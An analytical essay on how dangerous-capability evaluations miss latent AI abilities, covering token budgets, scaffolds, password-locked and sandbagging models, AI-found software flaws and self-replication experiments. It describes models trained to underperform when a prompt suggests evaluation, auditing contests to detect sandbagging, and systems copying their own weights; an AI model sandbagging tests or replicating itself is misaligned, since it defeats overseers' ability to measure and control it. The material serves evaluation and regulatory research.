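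A long attempt at one of AISI's hacking tasks costs about $10 on average, according to the institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, so an attacker could try 500 times for about $5,000. A tester who wanted to rule out a 1% success rate on a single task would need about 300 attempts, costing about $3,000. But the tester has to cover every task an attacker might choose, and 300 attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's set would cost more than $200,000.

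Standard tests usually give a model only a few attempts at each task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models five attempts and counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two succeeded. This rule is sensible for tracking progress because it excludes lucky successes. But a model that can take over a network one time in five is already over most red lines, and it would fail to meet this standard about 74% of the time.

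The arithmetic sometimes overstates the danger. Attempts are seldom fully independent, and a model that misunderstands a target may repeat the mistake in all 500 attempts. Extra attempts also help an attacker only if someone can recognise the one that worked and the failures do the attacker no harm. In hacking, a working exploit is usually obvious, although failed attempts may set off alarms. A novice with 500 different laboratory protocols would have no easy way to tell which was right, and trying each could take weeks. Testers should therefore base the number of attempts on how many a real attacker could make.

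### What better elicitation has been worth

The best-known early estimate of the elicitation gap comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). To compare improvements measured on very different tests, the paper converts each into training computation. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and an unaided model would need computation C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score on that test as much as training with five times the computation would have.

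Most of the reviewed techniques had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Chain-of-thought prompting, which encourages the model to work through a problem step by step before it answers, improved results on many tests as much as a more than ninefold increase in training computation would. It needed no extra training, although running the model took about ten times as much computation. Fine-tuning, where a technique required it, typically took less than 1% of the computation used for the original training.

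Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single figure. A gain on one kind of test is also weak evidence of gains on others, since learning to use a calculator doesn't make a model better at history. The figures are now mainly of historical interest because developers train their models to reason step by step, so testers get that gain without asking for it. But anyone who tested a model before this technique was known would have underestimated the model's abilities, however careful they were.

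Scaffolds have produced larger jumps. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 test of whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. The model first succeeded in 5% of cases. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, it succeeded in 71% on a single attempt and in 100% when it could try several times. A ban with a 50% threshold would have permitted this model based on the first result. This is an extreme case, and Barnett and Thiergart expect that newer models, which developers train to act as agents, may depend less on scaffolds, though they call the prediction very uncertain.

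### Budgets of tokens and time

Testers limit how much text a model may process, how many steps it may take or how long it may run, because long runs are expensive. These limits used to matter little because older models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so they mostly kept failing even with a larger budget. AISI and the security company Irregular found that this had changed for models released since November 2025, which could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

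AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that standard tests miss some abilities because they limit how many tokens a model can use. The number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a task would take a skilled human, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to be the ones that red lines cover. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

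AISI's headline measure is the longest hacking task that the best models can reliably complete. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The second figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set as of May 2026 took 12 hours. But even with only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got near-perfect results on the longest tasks, AISI reported that month.

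A small token budget can also hide how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models from the past year, task length grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI used the smaller budget when it estimated that task length doubles every 4.7 months. If the same correction applied to that estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and a regulator with a safety margin of two doublings would have under six months of warning instead of more than nine. This is only an illustration, because the correction comes from a shorter period than the estimate.

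McFadyen and colleagues, who also work at AISI, tested whether the effect extends beyond hacking. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual, summarised the earlier part of a run when it became too long for the model's memory, and let the models submit more than one answer.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
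|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

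The mathematics figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small because the usual budgets for those tests had already grown large enough to capture most of the gain. Budgets still affect results on software tasks. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%.

On HealthBench, however, every model's performance levelled off within the usual small token budget, probably because a model has no way to check its answer to a medical question, while it can test an exploit by running it. If so, too small a token budget is a bigger problem in tests of hacking than in written tests of biological knowledge.

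Even in hacking, a larger token budget doesn't always help much. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), doubling the limit to 5 million tokens hardly helped one model, although it had run out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench exercises it failed, because the model was verbose. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but that on BOTS v1, a defensive exercise, the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as some of the others. So a model that reaches the limit has not necessarily been held back by it, and testers have to raise the limit to find out.

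A model's score also depends on how it may spend its budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised scores on all five tests in the table, by between 6 and 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points if the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9 if it didn't. Dividing the same total budget among ten separate attempts raised success on HealthBench from 50% to 78%, although longer runs had barely helped there. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. No single arrangement worked best in every case, so testers who try only one will probably underestimate some models.

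A small budget complicates the older-model check because it holds back new models more than old ones, which can make a real jump look like gradual progress. The fairest comparison is to test every model across the same wide range of budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend.

### Refusals counted as failures

Many scoring programs record only whether the model completed the task. Suppose a model faces 100 tasks, completes 20, tries and fails at 20, and refuses the other 60. Its score is 20%, but it succeeded at half of the tasks it attempted. Without its safety training, it might complete between 20 and 80 of the 100. If a report gives only the 20% score, readers can't tell how many of the remaining tasks the model failed and how many it refused.

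Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of research in which safety training, and "unlearning" methods meant to delete dangerous knowledge, often hid an ability without removing it. Specially worded prompts or a little fine-tuning could still bring it out.

Testers can address this by using a version of the model that does not refuse, as OpenAI's framework requires. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this gives testers an advantage over attackers only as long as nobody steals the weights. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training aimed only at open refusals might leave a model that agrees to every request and then does the work badly. A transcript without refusals is therefore weak evidence that safety training no longer affects the score.

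### Tasks that nobody thought to test

Even thorough elicitation will miss an ability if the test leaves out the relevant task. Testers choose tasks based on a threat model, which describes who might harm whom, and how. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the threat model to identify the few abilities that would make a critical difference, such as those that remove a bottleneck for attackers or let them work at a larger scale.

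Their example is an official who has to decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and who worries about software developers attacking the critical infrastructure where they work. These insiders already know the network, so the official only needs to test whether the system can help them move undetected from one machine to another. This is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget. But if another regulator later relies on the same results to judge the danger from outsiders, nobody will have tested whether the system can research a target from outside, which outsiders need to do.

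A test meant to measure how well a model finds software flaws can end up measuring how well it exploits them. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, testers want to know whether a model can discover new flaws, so they give it a program with a known one. The model may remember the flaw if it was in the training data, or look it up if it has internet access. Without internet access, the model works under a handicap that real attackers don't have. The hacking results of 2026 show how much a model's skill at finding flaws can differ from its skill at exploiting them.

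Companies commit to very little searching for risks outside their lists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers 12 companies, most of which scored close to zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Barnett and Thiergart give an example of what such a search might have to find: a language model trained partly on genetic data might recognise biological threats that people have overlooked.

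### Tests that end at release

Most thresholds apply to a model at the time its developer tests it, but what people can do with the model keeps changing as they write better scaffolds, connect it to new tools or fine-tune it for particular jobs. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million. Fine-tuning at 1% of that cost would take $500,000, and some techniques needed only 0.01%, or $5,000. Far more organisations could therefore have afforded to improve the model than to train it.

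Falling prices have a similar effect. An ordinary criminal may be unable to afford 50 million tokens when a company releases a model, but able to afford them easily two years later. AISI therefore expects abilities that are too expensive to use at first to become accessible over time, even if nobody discovers anything new about the model.

Davidson and colleagues propose a safety margin for this reason. The right size is hard to set because the margin has to cover improvements not yet invented, and past gains vary too much between tasks to give a reliable average.

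### Planting an ability and trying to recover it

Testers seldom find out which abilities they have missed, so natural cases are hard to study. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid abilities on purpose. They fine-tuned a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to restore its full performance without the password. They could measure how much there was to recover by comparing the model's scores with and without the password. If a model scores 20% without the password, 80% with it, and 74% without it after elicitation, the method has recovered 54 of 60 points, or 90% of the gap.

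Fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, presumably because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Fine-tuning on some subjects also recovered hidden performance on others, in some cases even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

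Fine-tuning did less well in several situations that a real tester might face:

- When the examples came from a weaker model, performance improved but stayed below the true level, however many examples there were. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude.
- Examples from a subject outside the range used for locking were not very effective.
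- Without examples, the researchers could still reward the model for correct answers. This often worked, but a locked model that almost never answered correctly gave them nothing to reward.
- Small models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models that had acquired it through later fine-tuning.

The need for good examples is the most troubling limitation for a ban. If a model can do something that no human expert can, nobody can write the examples. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about new kinds of software flaws. Testers can also hardly write a correct demonstration of how to make a pandemic pathogen, so in biology they would have to train the model on safer substitutes and hope the effect carries over.

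Later experiments give conflicting results about which recovery methods work. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared methods on models with hidden abilities. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the abilities, though only fine-tuning worked on code generation, and activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it runs, failed.

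Le and colleagues traced that failure to the way researchers had applied steering. As a model processes text, it represents its current state as a long list of numbers, h. Le and colleagues compared these numbers when the model was performing normally and when it was underperforming, and took the average difference as a direction, v. Earlier researchers had added a fixed amount along such a direction. Le and colleagues instead replaced the model's position on it with t*, the position it has when performing normally:

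h → h − (h·v)v + t*v

In one small model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position +68. Accuracy stayed low until they had moved the model about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Resetting the position to zero therefore stopped short and recovered only 26% of the gap. Going all the way recovered between 94% and 101% in 11 models of different sizes. (A figure above 100% means that the model did slightly better than with the password.)

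The method needs as few as two to five pairs of examples and no retraining, but each pair must include a case in which the model shows its full ability, which a tester who only suspects a hidden ability may not have. On a set of locked models that Hofstätter's group had published, the method recovered 94% and 99% of the gap in two cases but only 44% in a third. It also failed on "circuit-broken" models, which developers have trained to scramble their own internal state whenever a forbidden subject comes up.

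*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) shows that fine-tuning is not reliably the best way to recover abilities, even those hidden by password locks. The experiment used two versions of Mistral, a small open-weight model. The base version was trained only to continue text, and the other was also trained to follow instructions. The figures show accuracy after each recovery attempt.

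| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Changing selected internal components | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |
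| Adding random noise to the parameters | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

Fine-tuning recovered little of the ability in the two locked models, although five worked examples in an ordinary prompt did well. Fine-tuning results also varied between repetitions, by as much as 17 points either way for the locked base model. Worked examples missed much of the ability in the circuit-broken base model. No method was best in every column, so a negative result from one of them is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

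The models in these experiments were small, and the locks were simple. A planted ability may be easier to recover than a natural one because the researchers have just trained the model to use it. Greenblatt and colleagues mention this possibility. Recovery rates for planted abilities are therefore probably higher than they would be for natural ones.

### Models that do worse when tested

A model can sandbag without planning to. Taylor and colleagues describe three possible causes: a training error might make a model underperform, a dishonest developer might train it to, or a future model might do so to pursue an aim of its own. Greenblatt and colleagues compare the second case to Volkswagen hiding its cars' true emissions from regulators.

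According to Taylor and colleagues, leading models already have some of the skills needed to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. The models can show awareness that they are being evaluated, behave differently when they are, and imitate a weaker system. Taylor and colleagues also think that today's models are unlikely to escape basic monitoring if they sandbag. Le and colleagues trained a small model to sandbag by rewarding it for wrong answers whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. It then answered 85% of questions correctly in ordinary use and 4% when the prompt contained such a cue. This shows that training can create a large gap between a model's performance in tests and in ordinary use, but not that it has done so in any commercial model.

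Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, staged a contest to find out whether testers would notice a model underperforming. One team prepared five versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and a second team had to identify them. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal states, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still fewer than guessing would get on average.

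Recovering the hidden performance was much easier than detecting sandbagging. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model, while training on other tasks, or against refusals, did not. The single example sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not show which models had been sandbagging. This is fairly good news for a ban, because a regulator checking whether a model exceeds a limit needs its full score but not the reason its earlier score was low. But the tests had clear right answers, and both underperforming models were password-locked versions of the same original, so the result may not hold for open-ended tasks or for a model that resists the training.

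### What a negative result must document

A bare statement that a model failed a dangerous task gives a regulator almost nothing to judge it by. AISI asks testers to publish the limits they set on tokens, steps, time and cost, so that readers can tell a weak model from a constrained test. The other causes of missed abilities call for further entries. A usable report would include:

- the exact version of the model, and whether it still had its safety training
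- the threat the testers had in mind, and the related tasks they left out
- the tools, scaffold and prompts, and the source and quality of any examples used for fine-tuning
- the number of attempts at each task, with refusals counted separately from failures
- the scores at several budgets, up to the largest
- the date or event after which someone must repeat the test, such as the release of a much better scaffold.

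Scores at several budgets show whether the model was still improving when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score y at the largest budget with the score at half that budget:

g = (y(largest) − y(half)) / log₁₀ 2

The growth rate, g, is the number of percentage points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in token budget if it kept improving at the same rate. A g below one point counts as levelling off. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, g is about 10, and 43% is clearly not its limit. A low g is less conclusive, because a model also produces a flat line if it can't do any of the tasks or if its scaffold prevents it from using the extra tokens.

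Even a full record of a test's method doesn't show how often the method finds an ability the model has. Testers could measure this by having a separate team plant abilities in copies of the model, then trying to recover them under the same conditions as in the real test. If they recovered nine out of ten, and the test had the same 90% chance of exposing the dangerous ability, then finding nothing would lower a 50% estimate that the model has the ability to 9%. But ten trials are too few to be confident of that rate. Even ten recoveries out of ten would be compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. Natural abilities may also be harder to find than planted ones. If the test would expose only half of them, finding nothing would lower the estimate only to 33%.

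## When many deployed systems may already be over the line

A missed ability does the most damage to a ban when many models have it and anyone can download them. Researchers claim to have found this with both hacking and self-replication. Other testers reached conclusions that at first seem to contradict both claims.

### Cheap models and two showcased flaws

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of the model's skill was already widely available. Fort is the founder of AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws. He took two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, another operating system. He gave each model he tested only the function that contained the flaw, explained some of the context and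 asked for an assessment. The models had no tools, so they could not run the code or look up the published answer.

All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, a buffer overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler because it depends on a number growing too large and wrapping around to the other end of its range. Only GPT-OSS-120b, also a small open-weight model, worked out the full chain of reasoning that Anthropic had published. It also proposed essentially the same repair that OpenBSD had made. Kimi K2 worked out part of the chain. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, called the OpenBSD code robust.

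This version of the older-model check gives a minimum age for the ability. DeepSeek R1, which found the FreeBSD flaw, came out in January 2025, and even its revised version from that May is more than ten months older than the Mythos Preview announcement. Six of the eight models have public weights, and they come from five developers in the United States and China. A red line forbidding models that can recognise this kind of flaw in a function they are shown would have failed long before April 2026, and nobody could have withdrawn those with public weights.

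Recognising a flaw is only useful if the model can also recognise when code has none. After Fort published, a reader pointed out that he had given GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran both versions through six models, three times each. Every run on the original code found the flaw, but 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code also reported one. Only GPT-OSS-120b got the repaired code right every time, and with just three runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63%.

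Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of them flawed. A model that always flags the flawed function, but also flags two-thirds of the sound ones, produces 667 alarms, of which 666 are false. Checking them all is hardly better than reading the whole program. The repaired function looks very similar to the flawed one, so ordinary code should cause fewer mistakes, but even a 5% false-alarm rate would leave about 50 false alarms for one real flaw. Fort accepts that a model like this would give maintainers far too many false alarms. He argues that the system around the model has to filter its reports, and that this system provides most of the value.

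He also gave more than 25 models a short program that looks vulnerable but is not. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 correctly identified it as safe, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Neither did GPT-OSS-120b, the best of the small models on OpenBSD. Some of these results date from May 2025, and newer Anthropic models pass. Still, a regulator who chose models to test by size, price or general score would have missed some that had this skill.

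### Whole files, single functions and a model's own plan

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test of the same two flaws. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five existing models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability in it. Each model had eight runs per flaw. The models named the right function as their main finding in only one of 40 runs on the OpenBSD file and two of 40 on the FreeBSD file.

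The models did much better when Semgrep gave them the single function. Semgrep still concludes that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints", which is harsher than its own tables support. Given only the FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly identified the flaw and how it got past an existing check in all eight runs, but missed the top grade because they left out further details. Semgrep's results for DeepSeek R1 on that function are also worse in its text than in its tables.

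Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) used a method between these two, supplying the right file but letting the model decide how to divide it. In the FreeBSD case, the model split the file into 42 pieces, and a separate agent examined each piece, with permission to read the rest of the project. The table compares results for the two models that both companies tested. For Semgrep, it counts runs whose main finding was at least partly correct, and for Vidoc, runs that found the same underlying flaw as Mythos Preview.

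| Model and flaw | Whole file, one request (Semgrep) | Single function (Semgrep) | File divided by the model (Vidoc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Opus 4.6, OpenBSD | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenBSD | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |

The first two rows show a large elicitation gap. Opus 4.6 never gave either flaw as its main finding when it read a whole file at once, but it found both every time when a scaffold made it work through the file piece by piece, without a person telling it which piece mattered. The last row is a reason not to read too much into the single-function results. GPT-5.4 could say something sensible about the OpenBSD function when given it alone, but it never reported the flaw when given the whole file.

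Vidoc also tested the models on three other programs. Both models found a flaw in how Botan, a cryptography library, decides which certificates to trust. They produced useful leads in the video software FFmpeg but missed the flaw itself. In the closest run on wolfSSL, another cryptography library, the model identified a missing check but got its purpose wrong, and so misjudged the danger.

Giving the agents the right file still helps them considerably, because an operating system has many thousands of files. Vidoc spent less than $30 per file, so an attacker could scan 1,000 files for less than $30,000. A criminal group could afford that, and cheaper models would lower the cost. The larger obstacle may be false alarms from the other files, and Vidoc does not report how many its agents raised even in the right file.

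All three companies sell security products, and their conclusions suit their business. Fort and Vidoc argue that the model matters less than the system built around it, and they sell such systems. Semgrep found that models do best when conventional software first picks out the suspicious code, and admits that it welcomed this result. Anthropic has interests as well. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* repeats a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding Mythos Preview back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. The results themselves are fairly easy to check, since Fort published his transcripts and Semgrep published its results for each run.

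### What was latent and what was not

Many parties had the latent capability to recognise a simple flaw in an isolated function. Opus 4.6, at least, also had the latent capability to find a flaw within a given file, but Anthropic could have restricted that model. None of the three tests required a model to search a whole project unaided, so they don't show whether existing models could do it. They also don't show how far ahead Mythos Preview was, because none of the companies ran it in the same set-up. Epoch AI suspects that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Skill at building exploits would help with both, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

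The evidence on exploits is weaker still. Fort told his models which protections were missing and asked how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and their answers were good. He then described the main practical difficulty, that the attack needed over 1,000 bytes and the flaw left room for about 304. Mythos Preview had solved this by spreading the attack over 15 requests. None of the other models proposed that, although several proposed alternatives that might have worked. Fort did not test these alternatives, and Vidoc did not attempt an exploit.

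One released model, Opus 4.6, had already come closer, building an exploit for the same flaw with a person guiding it. That exploit is almost certainly the one listed in *$ cat bugs.txt*, the security firm Calif's list of its publications. The entry is dated 31 March 2026, a week before the Mythos Preview announcement.

Older models seem to have lacked even that. Anthropic reports on a benchmark that gives models known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and later models made any progress towards controlling the program. Unless older models could have done this with a better scaffold, the skill of building exploits was new in 2026, while the skill of recognising flaws had been spreading for a year or more. A ban that referred only to "hacking ability" would not have distinguished between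 these skills.

### Systems that copy themselves

Nine months after the Beijing statement set a red line against self-copying systems, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that models anyone could download had already crossed it. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), they report that a system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B created a separate, working copy of itself in 5 of 10 trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in 9 of 10. Neither model was among the strongest of its time, and OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of risk for stronger models.

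A follow-up from the same group, *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention* (2025), covered 32 systems. Eleven replicated themselves, including one with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers also found that models with stronger general capabilities succeeded more often.

Taken at face value, this is a clear case of the second sign of failure. Llama 3.1 had been public for more than four months when the first paper appeared, developers' tests had shown no hint of a problem, and nobody could recall the copies.

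How much the result means depends on what the researchers supplied. They gave each model a scaffold for planning and running commands, access to a computer that already held the model's own files, and an instruction to replicate. A trial succeeded if a second copy was running independently of the first. The task was therefore routine work for a competent system administrator, and the model did not have to steal its weights from a guarded server, pay for a computer, or keep the copy running while somebody tried to shut it down.

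Obtaining the weights is among the hardest steps for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, but it is trivial for open-weight models such as Llama or Qwen, whose weights are already on the internet. The Fudan experiments therefore left out less of the problem for these models than critics might assume, though they still left out how a copy would pay for computing power and survive.

*RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, tests these missing parts. It divides self-replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, setting up copies on other computers, and keeping them running for long periods. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families of tests, and in 9 when counting only the hardest versions. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights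 out of lightly protected systems. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that the remaining gaps could soon close.

Those scores allow ten attempts at each task. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time. It could therefore score 50% in each of the four areas and still have almost no chance of completing all four in a single run.

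Models have improved since then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests at 60%, up from 5% in 2023. The tests still covered separate tasks in controlled settings, but a rise that large makes the institute's earlier reassurance about Claude 3.7 Sonnet a poor guide to later models.

The Fudan and AISI results are compatible. By the end of 2024, widely available models could copy themselves on a computer that somebody had prepared for them, but in spring 2025 even the best models still could not be expected to spread and survive by themselves. The latent capability that the Fudan group found was only one part of the ability that makes self-replication dangerous. As with hacking, widely available models could already do the part that remained after somebody else had done the preparation.

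### Why the number of holders matters

If only one company offers a model as a service, it can respond to a newly discovered ability by blocking certain requests, watching for suspicious accounts, allowing only vetted customers to use the model for security work, or switching the model off. It can do all this within days, for every user at once. But a government can only order the company to make these changes, and a company in another country may refuse. If three companies offer models with the same ability, the danger lasts until the slowest company acts.

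None of this works for an open-weight model. A developer can remove the files from its website, and a government can order other websites to do the same, but people who have already downloaded the model keep it. They can run it without any record of their requests and publish modified versions under other names. If someone later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, defenders can't withdraw the model. They can still prepare for its misuse by repairing software, tightening identity checks at cloud companies or screening orders for dangerous materials.

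If a regulator restricts a hosted model because of a test result that later proves wrong, the provider can restore access the next day. But nobody can correct the error if a wrong result leads the regulator to permit the release of a model's weights. Permitting an open model may therefore require a more reliable test than permitting a hosted one.

Public access to a model probably shortens the time it takes to discover a latent capability. Fort, Semgrep and the Fudan group could test open models without asking permission, whereas outsiders could not run the same tests on Mythos Preview. But public access also removes the main use of the discovery, because copies that people have already downloaded cannot be recalled.

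### How soon open models catch up

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. For a ban, it is roughly the period in which withdrawing a model would still do some good. Epoch AI's *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) estimated the lag at about a year. In October 2025, Epoch AI put it at around three months on average, based on its general index of ability. The two estimates use different methods, so the lag probably shrank by less than the difference between them. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking ability, four to seven months, is more relevant to a red line, and it has also fallen.

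Any delay in detecting the ability comes out of this period:

time left to act = open-weight lag − detection delay

AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra almost three months after the model's release. If a government had waited for them, a lag of four to seven months would have left it one to four months to respond. For recognising flaws like the one in FreeBSD, the detection delay was at least ten months. Open-weight models already had the ability by then, so there would have been no time to respond.

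An average lag is also only a rough guide to the lag for any single ability. Open-weight models may be months behind closed models in writing exploits but level with them in spotting flaws. The lag normally runs from a closed model's release, though the company may have had the model for some time before then. A developer that reports a dangerous ability when it first finds it, instead of at release, gives everyone else more time to act.

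### The PHP flaws

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server remotely. News reports credited the discovery to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI had released by July.

The people involved make a narrower claim. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Calif with finding one of the flaws with Sol, and adds that another security company, Wiz, independently found both. Calif's *php2shell* (2026) credits the pair jointly to Calif, OpenAI and Wiz. PHP fixed 18 more flaws on 19 November, which are easy to confuse with the two from October. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes one of these 18 to the security firm Depthfirst, which used unnamed frontier models tuned for security work.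 Sol is therefore linked to one of the October flaws, but there is no good evidence linking it to the November ones.

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, Calif's researchers began their audit on 30 July and had identified an exploitable flaw by 11 August. But PHP's maintainers had already known of the underlying problem since 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The maintainers did not consider it serious at first, and then disagreed about how to fix it without breaking other software.

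Before release, OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach the Critical level for hacking. It described the model as better at helping people find and repair flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. The PHP discovery fits that description, since a skilled researcher directed the work, and it also fits Sol's existing High rating. OpenAI's tests had therefore detected roughly this level of ability, and OpenAI released the model with safeguards. Under a ban on models that help experts find critical flaws, the release would be a failure to act on a known result, not a case of latent capability.

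A discovery in WordPress, the website software, is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's judgement. In July, the security firm Searchlight Cyber set GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to work on the WordPress source code. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the team adapted a prompt OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem and told the model what kind of attack to look for. The model found a flaw and used it to gain full remote control of the server in just over ten hours. The computing cost about $25, and exploit brokers would pay $500,000 for the result, according to Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) calls the flaw the first of its kind in WordPress's core for almost a decade.

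The WordPress result comes uncomfortably close to OpenAI's Critical level, which a model can reach by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The main doubts are whether WordPress counts as hardened and how often the model would succeed on other targets. Giving an older model the same prompt, the same code and ten hours would help show whether the ability was latent before Sol existed.

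For now, Sol's abilities are available only through a service that OpenAI controls. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* explains that the PHP researcher had access through OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which vets its users heavily. Hacktron, also a security firm, then tested how far behind open-weight models were. It gave five models a working PHP exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different target, an isolated copy of the software that runs Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and Sol in just over six. Of the three open-weight models, GLM 5.3 got partway but had not taken over the remote target after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed at the first step.

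The test involved only one exploit and one target, and a better scaffold might have helped the open models. But it suggests that skill at writing exploits was still concentrated in a few companies in October 2026, long after skill at recognising flaws had spread. Hacktron thinks this and the difficulty of making money from stolen data may partly explain why criminals had not used the PHP flaws on a large scale by 26 October. Infosecurity Magazine reports that from 30 October attackers used the flaws against security equipment, in some cases installing back doors and destructive software.

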